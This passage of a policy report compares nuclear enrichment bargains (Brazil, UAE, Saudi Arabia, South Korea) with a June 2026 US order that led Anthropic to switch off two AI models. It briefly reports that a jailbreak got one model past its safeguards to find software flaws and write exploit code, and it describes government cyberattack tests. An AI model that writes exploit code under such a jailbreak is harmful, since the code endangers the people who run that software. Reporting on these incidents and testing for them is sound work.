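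The principle of equal treatment fits the votes best. Brazil has defended it under governments of the left and the right, and Brazil (2026) told the review conference that the Article IV right was "neither conditional nor derivative". But the principle is also convenient for Brazil, which already enriches uranium and so loses nothing by defending the right to do so. Brazil has also made exceptions to the principle, such as joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1996, whose members restrict what they sell to others.

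A dependable American supply in the 1970s might have weakened the case for the German enrichment plant, which failed anyway. It would probably not have stopped the navy's enrichment work, because no supplier was offering fuel for its submarine. Squassoni and Fite suggested in 2005 that Brazil might give up Resende in exchange for a larger package, which could include help with naval reactors and Angra 3, joint ownership of a plant, or support for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Fuel was a minor part of that package, and no government made Brazil such an offer.

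### How Brazil differs from Iran

Plant size does not explain the difference between Brazil and Iran. Brazil's plant at Resende has about fifteen times the enrichment capacity that the 2015 nuclear agreement allowed Iran, and could in theory produce enough material each year for about seven simple gun-type bombs. Both countries also began enriching in secret, and both refuse to give up enrichment.

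Brazil, however, was outside the NPT when it hid its programme, and it put its plants under inspection before it joined. Iran was a member and broke its inspection agreement. Brazil enriches uranium for its power reactors to about 4.3%. Its navy may enrich up to 19.9% for research reactors but must notify the IAEA and ABACC first. Iran enriched to 60%, a level none of its reactors used. Brazil also let its main rival send inspectors, and Iran has no such arrangement with any of its neighbours.

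Other governments have treated Brazil and Iran differently. In October 2004, while the Resende dispute was still open, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, said that Brazil could not be compared with Iran. The IAEA's Rafael Grossi has told Brazil's energy minister that the agency "encourages the continuous development of the fuel cycle in Brazil", according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions to nuclear development*.

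This trust depends on Brazilian politics as well as on inspections. In 2025 the same energy minister, Alexandre Silveira, said that Congress would eventually have to review the constitution's limit to peaceful uses, but that the government was keeping to it for now, according to Army Recognition's *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons*. Amending the constitution would be public, and Argentine inspectors would still visit the plants. But Brazil would already have the centrifuges, and without the Additional Protocol the IAEA would have fewer ways to look for undeclared ones.

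## Accepting or resisting a no-enrichment clause: the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and South Korea

Iran and Brazil refused to give up enrichment, but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave it up in a binding agreement with the United States in 2009. American officials call this promise, usually combined with the Additional Protocol, the "gold standard" for 123 agreements. *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026) counts 26 such agreements in force, of which only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the standard. Saudi Arabia rejected the same terms for years and signed an agreement without them in July 2026. South Korea, which built the Emirati reactors, is negotiating for enrichment rights of its own.

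### What the Emirates signed away

The Bush administration signed a first version of the 123 agreement with the UAE on 15 January 2009, days before it left office. That version already allowed Washington to cancel the agreement if the UAE abandoned its policy of not enriching uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *USA signs 123 Agreement with UAE*. The two governments then revised the text, mainly to add an explicit ban on enrichment. They signed the new version on 21 May, and it took effect on 17 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009) contains the full text.

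Article 7 bars the UAE from having enrichment or reprocessing plants on its territory, and from any activity there "relating to" either process, which includes research. The ban does not cover plants abroad, so the UAE could still buy a share in one, as Iran did in Eurodif. If the UAE breaks the ban, the United States can stop cooperating, end the agreement on 90 days' notice and demand the return of what it supplied, paying fair market value. The agreement runs for 30 years, but the ban continues after that for as long as American material or equipment remains in the country. The UAE also had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before it could receive any American nuclear exports.

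In return for being the first country to accept such a ban in a 123 agreement, the UAE obtained a clause confirming that its conditions would be "no less favorable" than those the United States gave any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If one of those states gets a better agreement, the UAE can ask for the details and then for talks on amending its own. The United States has to consult but does not have to agree to any change. The clause covers only nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States, so the enrichment that Iran kept under the 2015 nuclear deal would probably not have counted.

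### What they got in return

Ten days after the agreement took effect, a South Korean consortium led by the utility KEPCO won a contract worth about $20 billion to build four 1,400 MW reactors at Barakah, in the west of Abu Dhabi. The last reactor began commercial operation in 2024. The American agreement mattered to the sale because the reactor is based on an American design and uses American parts.

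The Emirati nuclear company bought its fuel widely. In 2012 it signed six contracts worth about $3 billion, meant to cover the first 15 years of operation:

| Company | Natural uranium | Conversion | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Tinto | Yes | | |
| Uranium One | Yes | | |
| ConverDyn (United States) | | Yes | |
| Urenco | | | Yes |
| Areva (France) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tenex (Russia) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

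The enrichment therefore came from three of the four groups that dominate the world market, and those three answer to governments that are unlikely to cut off the same customer at the same time. Fabrication is the weak point, because a KEPCO subsidiary makes the assemblies and Ukraine's experience suggests that replacing it would take years.

These contracts protect the UAE better than the American promise does. In Article 4 the United States undertook to "endeavor" to ensure a reliable fuel supply, the same weak verb that the six supplier governments had used in 2006. Either side may end the agreement if the other breaches certain articles, which include the enrichment ban but not Article 4. If Washington stopped sending fuel, the UAE would still be bound not to enrich, and its only recourse under the agreement would be negotiation or another peaceful procedure that both sides accept. A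 more useful provision requires the two governments, when they decide how much American fuel the UAE may hold, to take into account that it cannot enrich its own. India's Tarapur agreement had no such provision.

The UAE also got support it needed in Congress. While Congress was reviewing the agreement, Stein (2009) listed worries about the country's export controls, human rights record and relations with Iran. He still expected approval, because the administration and some leading members of Congress thought the renunciation was strong enough to prevent proliferation and would set a precedent. President Obama told Congress that the agreement could serve as a model for the region.

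### Whether there was a programme to give up

There is little sign that the UAE had plans to enrich uranium, although World Nuclear News wrote in 2009 that it had "renounced plans" to do so. The government had announced its policy of not enriching in a white paper in March 2008, more than a year before Article 7 existed. In 2009 testimony to Congress, published by the Acronym Institute, an American official said the UAE had "concluded that indigenous fuel cycle capabilities are not needed" and expected to hire a foreign consortium to build and operate its first reactors while it trained its own people. The UAE did not yet have the staff to run a power station, so it was a long way from being able to enrich uranium.

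The best evidence that the UAE might have pursued enrichment is its trade history. The Washington Institute (2009) reported that the UAE had been a transit point for Pakistan's purchases of weapons-related equipment until 2004, and that a son of its then ruler had visited Pakistan's enrichment plant in 1999. The UAE therefore had better connections to centrifuge suppliers than most newcomers. But letting parts pass through Dubai doesn't show that the UAE planned to use them, and the Washington Institute's complaint was about lax controls and an unconvincing need for nuclear power.

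The UAE took only about four months to renegotiate and accept a permanent legal ban in place of a weaker commitment, which also suggests that it did not value enrichment highly.

The UAE also gave up little money by forgoing enrichment. Barakah's reactors have a combined capacity of 5,600 MW and need about 820,000 SWU a year, which would cost $89 million at the 2025 American price. An enrichment plant of that size would cost about $950 million to build at Urenco's cost per unit of capacity. Loan repayments and electricity alone would come to between $81 million and $89 million a year. At the price Brazil is paying for its Resende plant, the repayments alone would be about $170 million a year.

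The Emirati case therefore shows that a government without an enrichment programme will give up the right to enrich if that helps it get reactors. It is weak evidence on whether a fuel guarantee can stop a government that has already started to enrich. The ban may still have had an effect after 2009, because a later Emirati government might have become interested in enrichment as Iran's uranium stockpile grew and the UAE acquired four reactors and a trained workforce. Under Article 7, that government would have had to break a treaty to start enriching.

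### Saudi Arabia: a study instead of a renunciation

Saudi Arabia has no power reactor. It has invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for two 1,400 MW units at Duwaiheen, near its borders with Qatar and the UAE. In 2023 its energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the kingdom would develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including LEU for export (Arms Control Association, 2026). Two reactors would need about 410,000 SWU of enrichment a year, worth about $44 million. A joint publication of the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency rated the known Saudi uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine, so domestic uranium does not improve the economics.

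Saudi Arabia has also given people reason to suspect a military motive, because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that it would get a nuclear bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. For years it refused the Emirati terms that the United States offered. After the 2015 nuclear deal, the Saudis asked why Washington would deny an ally the enrichment it had conceded to Iran, according to The Cipher Brief.

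The second Trump administration dropped the demand. The two energy ministers declared the negotiations complete on 18 November 2025 and signed the agreement in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presents it as the legal basis for a partnership lasting decades. Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), his administration first had to waive a legal restriction on submitting agreements with countries that lack the Additional Protocol.

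Under the agreement, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium that the United States supplies, or that American equipment produces, if both governments agree in writing after a two-year joint study. A plant with American technology could enrich to 5%, or to 20% if a further study supports it. Both limits exceed the 3.67% that Iran accepted in 2015. The United States does not have to supply centrifuges, and it has never transferred enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons. President Trump nevertheless posted that there would be "no enrichment of material". The study could lead to that outcome, but the agreement does not require it.

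Two side letters remain secret, and one may be more important than the public text. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that if the study does not support an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia will be free after ten years to enrich alone or with another partner. If that is right, Saudi Arabia's commitment not to enrich could end after ten years, while the UAE's lasts at least 30. Republican senators John Kennedy and Rand Paul were among the members of Congress who asked the administration to release the letters, according to The Pulse of NH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*.

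Inspection is also looser. The IAEA will apply a bilateral safeguards agreement, instead of the Additional Protocol, to "covered sites", where Saudi Arabia and the United States work together. Inspectors can visit those sites on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. The Arms Control Association reads the text as giving them no right to visit undeclared places elsewhere in the country, although providing that access is the main purpose of the Additional Protocol. Energy Secretary Chris Wright defended the arrangement by claiming that only two American partners had accepted the protocol, but Menton points out that all except Argentina and Brazil have accepted it.

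Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Saudi Arabia could have gone to China or Russia, and that Washington had to adjust its agreements to competition. He has a point about reactors, which both countries actively sell, but his argument is weaker for enrichment. Both already cooperate with Saudi Arabia, yet neither has given it enrichment technology, and Russia prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their whole lifetime.

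In exchange for the looser terms, Saudi Arabia promised the United States that it would work with "qualified suppliers" on reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle. Most of these suppliers are likely to be American, though the two governments can add others. If the promise covers most of its fuel, Saudi Arabia will have fewer suppliers than the UAE and a better argument for making its own fuel.

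By early December 2026 the US-Saudi agreement was close to taking effect. It takes effect automatically after 90 days of congressional session unless both chambers vote against it. Reuters' *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* notes that Congress has never passed a disapproval resolution on nuclear cooperation. Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey expected a vote on their resolution within days, with little chance of success, according to Mediafax's *Senatul SUA vrea să blocheze acordul nuclear cu Arabia Saudită*. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from a Washington institute on the Gulf states, expected the agreement to enter into force later that month.

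Actual cooperation may take longer. White House officials insist that it depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the text contains no such condition. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and could attach conditions to exports, as Congress once did for exports to China.

### South Korea: a large operator that wants its own plant

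South Korea has a much better economic case for enriching its own uranium. Its light-water reactors have a combined capacity of about 24,000 MW and need roughly 3.5 million SWU a year, about four-fifths of what Urenco's New Mexico plant can produce. A South Korean plant could therefore be large enough to compete on cost, although the country would first need a working centrifuge.

South Korea has given up enrichment before. In a 1992 joint declaration, North and South Korea each promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants, but North Korea broke the promise. In 2004, South Korea admitted that some of its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000 without telling the IAEA.

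South Korea's current agreement with the United States took effect on 25 November 2015 and runs for twenty years, according to *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era* (Orta, 2026). It allows South Korea to enrich uranium to below 20%, but only if a high-level commission of the two governments agrees. For ten years the United States did not let South Korea use this route.

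That changed after a summit in October 2025. The White House fact sheet, quoted in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025), says that the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. This commits the United States to a process, within the existing agreement and American law, but sets no date, capacity or enrichment level. The two governments held their first talks on it in Seoul on 2 and 3 June 2026. The Standard's *US South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks* reported that South Korea's vice foreign minister, Park Yoon-joo, said enrichment was tied to revising the 2015 agreement. In September the Arms Control Association said that the negotiations were continuing and would not include transferring American technology.

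South Korean officials say they want to enrich uranium so they can offer fuel with the reactors they export, and to reprocess spent fuel to reduce waste, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*. The national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, called these purposes purely economic and denied any connection with weapons (Financial News' *Wi Sung-lac* (2025)). His denial is harder to believe because the same fact sheet also approves nuclear-powered attack submarines. Park said the submarines would need a separate agreement, since they put nuclear material to military use. Brazil's navy is an example of how closely civilian and military purposes can become connected.

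A supply guarantee would do little for South Korea's stated aims, because it would neither reduce its nuclear waste nor let Korean companies sell their own fuel abroad.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment at home | Banned | Possible by written agreement after a two-year study | Possible below 20% if a joint commission agrees |
| Additional Protocol | Required | Not required | In force |
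| Agreement runs for | 30 years from December 2009 | 30 years once in force | 20 years from November 2015 |
| Position in late 2026 | Can ask for better terms once the Saudi agreement takes effect | Awaiting the end of congressional review | Negotiating a revision |

### How one concession raises the price of the next promise

The UAE's promise not to enrich uranium helped it win American cooperation and approval in Congress. Saudi Arabia is about to get American cooperation for 30 years without making that promise. A newcomer comparing the two agreements would conclude that the promise is no longer necessary, and would want something extra for making it. Making the promise also hurts a government's prestige more than it used to, because a government that gives up enrichment while its neighbour keeps the option has to explain at home why it accepted less.

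The Emirati clause gives the UAE a legal procedure for acting on this comparison. The clause compares the terms of the agreements, and the Saudi terms are already more favorable on both enrichment and inspection, so the UAE would not have to wait until Saudi Arabia has a centrifuge. But the United States has to provide details only as far as its laws and its agreements with the other country allow, so it might withhold the secret letters. An amended agreement would also need a new proliferation assessment. The UAE might use the clause to get a written right to enrich, or to obtain something else in exchange for leaving Article 7 unchanged.

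Elsewhere the pressure is political. South Korea has asked for the same rights as Japan, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Japan has long had advance American consent to reprocess spent fuel. Saudi Arabia cited the concession to Iran, and Iran, which rejected the Emirati model in 2025, can now cite the concession to Saudi Arabia. The Arms Control Association expects this to make it harder for Washington to get Tehran to accept the Additional Protocol or suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years. Iran had refused to give up enrichment long before the Saudi agreement, so the agreement did not cause the deadlock, but it weakens the American argument that no country in the region needs an enrichment plant.

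Other suppliers may follow the American example. Since 2011, Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines have made the Additional Protocol, or a comparable regional arrangement, a condition for exporting enrichment technology. The guidelines are not binding, and they depend on each member expecting the others to comply. An American sale to Saudi Arabia based on a bilateral inspection agreement would give Russia or China an excuse to make exceptions for their own customers.

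Supporters of the Saudi agreement reply that the gold standard was never the norm, since 24 of the 26 agreements do not meet it. Most of those 24 partners have built no enrichment plant, because buying is cheaper. This is a good reason not to expect a rush of new plants. Wright said there was no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia in the near term, and the bombing of Iran's plants is a warning to anyone who wants to build one in the region. But most of the 24 agreements leave enrichment to a later American decision, whereas the Saudi one sets out a route to it for a country with no reactors.

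The right to enrich is therefore likely to spread faster than enrichment plants, but that still matters for inspection. If the UAE started building centrifuges today, other governments would know at once that it had broken its agreement, whatever reason it gave. If a country is allowed to enrich, they would have to work out what its centrifuges were for. If the Saudi agreement takes effect in December 2026, the joint study should finish around the end of 2028, but the UAE could ask for new terms straight away.

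## The American withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026

Foreign customers for American AI depend on US government decisions, as foreign customers for American reactor fuel do. In June 2026 the government restricted foreign access to two new models from Anthropic, an American AI developer, and the company switched them off for all its customers the same day. The general public got the more widely used model back after 18 days.

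### How users reach a frontier model

Most people who use a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, never have a copy of it. The developer keeps the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on computers it owns or rents. Users send requests over the internet through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests automatically. The model runs on the developer's computers, and users receive only the answer. Many companies build these requests into their coding software, sales platforms and internal tools, so some employees use a model without logging in to it, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

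The developer can withdraw a model from everyone at once by refusing requests. A reactor can run for months on the fuel in its core, but the user of an AI service has nothing in reserve. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download their weights. Whoever has a copy and enough computing power can keep running the model even if the developer or its government objects.

### Eighteen days

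Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to provide either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled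 both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, usually with no remedy under their contracts.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. Fable 5 stayed blocked. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and the exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign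 ones.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger.

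The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes him as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions another possible reason, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but this rests on a single source.

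Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. It also warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could release almost no new models. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

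Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. The dispute ended with Anthropic training a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them. This outcome fits both Sacks's claim that officials wanted a fix and Anthropic's view that the problem was small enough to fix in two weeks, so it does not show who was right.

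Some observers suspected the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. The government's treatment of another developer weakens this suspicion a little. According to Mayer Brown, that developer released its newest models first to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) mentions restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

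### A new use of export law

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules do not restrict. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had sent similar letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. This letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that allows controls where goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

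Mayer Brown considered the order unprecedented in several ways. The department treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many of its members thought the law did not yet cover it. The department also appeared to control the model itself rather than only its weights, and it applied a regulation about particular countries, such as China and Russia, to every foreigner.

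In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and gave 18 close allies preferential access. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. The June 2026 order, by contrast, had no list of allies and no published criteria.

Members of Congress questioned whether the department had followed the consultation procedure in the 2018 Act (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Because the department has since withdrawn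 the order, the court may never decide whether it was lawful, and the government could use the same method again.

### What allied governments said

The European Commission responded on 15 June that the controls should not be discriminatory and began assessing the effects on European users (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)).

The G7 leaders were meeting that week in Evian, France. President Emmanuel Macron urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself and warned that American companies could lose value if access went on and off like a light switch, according to Newsday (2026). He said it was a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger of such models but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", SecurityWeek reported. He also led talks on giving other countries access through "trusted partners",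 according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026) reports that he expected progress within weeks. Lutnick also used the phrase "trusted partners" in his letter of 26 June, but the partners he approved were American.

Politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). They meant that Europe should build or control its own models and computing power.

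The order was probably not aimed at allies. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the order covered foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available, and notes that Americans lost the models too. In *The Moonshot* (2026), the policy analyst Anton Leicht similarly calls the allies collateral damage of domestic policy. If this is right, an American promise never to use AI to put pressure on its allies would not have kept Fable 5 running.

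### National AI programmes before the order

Governments were already investing in their own AI. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 185 projects with public funding and an explicit link to national strategy up to June 2026. Of these, 59% provide infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers, 32% develop or adapt models, and 9% collect data. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The number of models they were training from scratch, all below the frontier, more than doubled from the end of 2024 to 21.

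Most of the money comes from a few countries. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, though the totals mix announced plans with money already spent. Woodward and Rogoyski compared several programmes in mid-2026:

| | Main projects | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Falcon open-weight models; a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus | American chips, with conditions on cooperation with China |
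| Saudi Arabia | A state company, HUMAIN, with over $100 billion in planned investment | American technology, under American rules |
| European Union | A €200 billion target, including four or five sites of about 100,000 chips each | Chips |
| India | Models for Indian languages | Capital and chips |
| Japan | Selected models and computing power as a fallback | Parts of the supply chain |

A national project can therefore leave a country exposed to the same supplier government. More than three-fifths of the projects in the CNAS index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Abu Dhabi, for example, is spending $3.54 billion on a cloud service that keeps government data in the emirate. But the service runs on Oracle's platform and Nvidia's chips, and Washington could restrict either company's exports.

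Some governments worried about dependence well before June. A South Korean consortium led by SK Telecom used government funding to help train a large open-weight model from scratch, partly to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models". The training took about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. CNAS lists other motives, including protecting sensitive data, attracting investment and serving local languages.

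### What changed after June

The CNAS data end in the month of the order, so they cannot show whether it led governments to start more projects. The number of projects was already rising fast, and any later increase would have to be compared with that trend. The European Union's new package on technological sovereignty was not a response to the order, since the Commission presented it a few days earlier, as *Fable 5* (Szczepanski 2026) notes.

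Graylin and Rosenwasser claim that three model releases were responses to the withdrawal. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model on 13 June, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published one a day later. Neither could have built a model so soon after the withdrawal, though they may have chosen the release date in response. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". This clearly refers to the withdrawal, but it shows that the company saw a sales opportunity, not that Japan's government changed its plans.

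Customers had also begun moving to Chinese open-weight models before the order. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the Chinese share of traffic rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. CEPA, another Washington think tank, argues that the ban pushed European and Asian customers further toward Chinese models. That is plausible, but the OpenRouter figures mostly reflect the earlier shift, and price would explain much of it.

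The clearest effects of the order are therefore political and legal. It showed that Washington could switch off a commercial model without notice, and allied leaders started discussing access with American companies within days. Woodward and Rogoyski expect other countries to build their own systems, as they did with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis, so Europe built Galileo despite its alliance with Washington. But the European, Russian and Chinese satellite systems together cost tens of billions of dollars, and catching up with the American AI companies would probably cost far more.

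### What a frontier model costs

Cost estimates differ widely because they include different things. The hardware and energy for a final training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs another $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

Leicht estimated the cost of a new developer that could catch up with the American companies and stay level with them. His total is about $500 billion over four years:

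| Item | Cost, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Existing supercomputers and rented computing power | 25 |
| Energy and electricity grids | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

Leicht is not a chip specialist and warns that his numbers could be well off, though he trusts the order of magnitude. His estimate includes the experiments before the final run, which use far more computing power than the run, and the cost of hiring researchers away from American companies. The European Union's planned sites would have at most 500,000 chips, about a sixth of what he thinks necessary. He thinks no single government outside the United States and China could pay for such a project, so he suggests starting with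 the EU, Canada and Australia. The project would still need American chips, which Washington could withhold, and he doubts that governments will attempt it.

The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a determined country can always build a model as capable as last year's. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and that a government could run such models for its sensitive work on its own computers for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

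An open-weight model is a better substitute for some tasks than for others. In July 2026 British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, with the best closed models, whose safeguards they had switched off. Kimi K3 broke through a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a second test, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 software flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on about 20. An open-weight model could keep much routine work going during a cut-off, but would be a weaker replacement for Mythos 5 in finding dangerous flaws before attackers do.

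## Proposed guarantees of access to AI

Researchers have proposed several ways to give countries a firmer claim to advanced AI than an ordinary customer has. Some proposals follow the nuclear bargain and would give access to governments that accept limits on their own AI development. Others would require no such limits and would provide access in exchange for money, minerals or land for data centres. Most of these arrangements are still only proposals, although Britain and Australia have signed looser agreements with AI companies.

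### Access in exchange for limits

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA. The agency would promote AI research and access to AI, develop safeguards, and check that countries follow them. A separate agreement would help enforce the safeguards by allowing only compliant countries to import the most advanced chips.

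To comply, a country would need national rules that the agency certifies. The rules would require AI companies to notify their government before training a frontier model, protect the weights from theft, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. The country could still develop its own models under these rules. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies run a joint public-private project to train frontier models. This project would absorb the remaining ones in a late phase, so a member would probably end up without a frontier programme of its own.

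The main inducement in Belfield's offer is chips. A large stock of advanced chips can train a new model as well as run someone else's, so the offer is closer to supplying centrifuges than fuel to countries that accept inspection.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made a stricter proposal. This American group expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP (the basic calculations that chips perform) and require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Anyone with more than 16 advanced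 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

Countries could keep using existing AI. Those that hesitated to join might receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and the coalition could sanction those that refused. Recipients would have to accept more than under any fuel scheme, because the treaty also restricts research. But the United States and China would accept the same limits, which makes the proposal more like ElBaradei's 2003 plan than Bush's 2004 plan. Other countries would not have an equal say in decisions, though, because those two would start as the only members of the treaty's executive council. The drafters concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

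*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers gentler versions. Leading AI states and companies could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the profits, and could make any of these depend on taking part in international safety agreements. The report also considers how sharing could slow a race. If a country trusted the promise of shared benefits, it might gain more by cutting its own AI investment and accepting them than by competing. The recipient would keep its rights, as in the looser nuclear bargain. The report warns that a supplier might go further and forbid recipients to develop competing models, which would undermine their ability to build an industry.

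Access in this report also includes being able to afford AI. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription came to at least 20% of average annual income in low-income countries. The report therefore discusses subsidies and lower prices for poorer countries, which the fuel banks did not offer. But subsidies depend on donors, and in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid. Recipients would have good reason to doubt larger promises about AI, and a country that had planned around them would be worse off if the donor backed out.

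### Access without a promise

Ten weeks after the June order, Merchant (2026) set out a strategy for Australia in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank. She thinks Australia cannot build a frontier model and should bargain for access to American ones. In her view, it should seek models as capable as those available inside the United States, without restrictions, and reliable American computing services on Australian soil for sensitive work.

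She would secure this through agreements at three levels. In a technology deal with Washington, Australia would ask to be exempt from export controls on frontier models. She cites the AUKUS defence pact as a precedent. Under it, the United States certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own and stopped requiring licences for much defence trade. AI companies would promise the Australian government timely access to new models and agree not to put Australian customers behind American ones. Cloud companies that want to build data centres in Australia would commit to capacity, continuity and prices.

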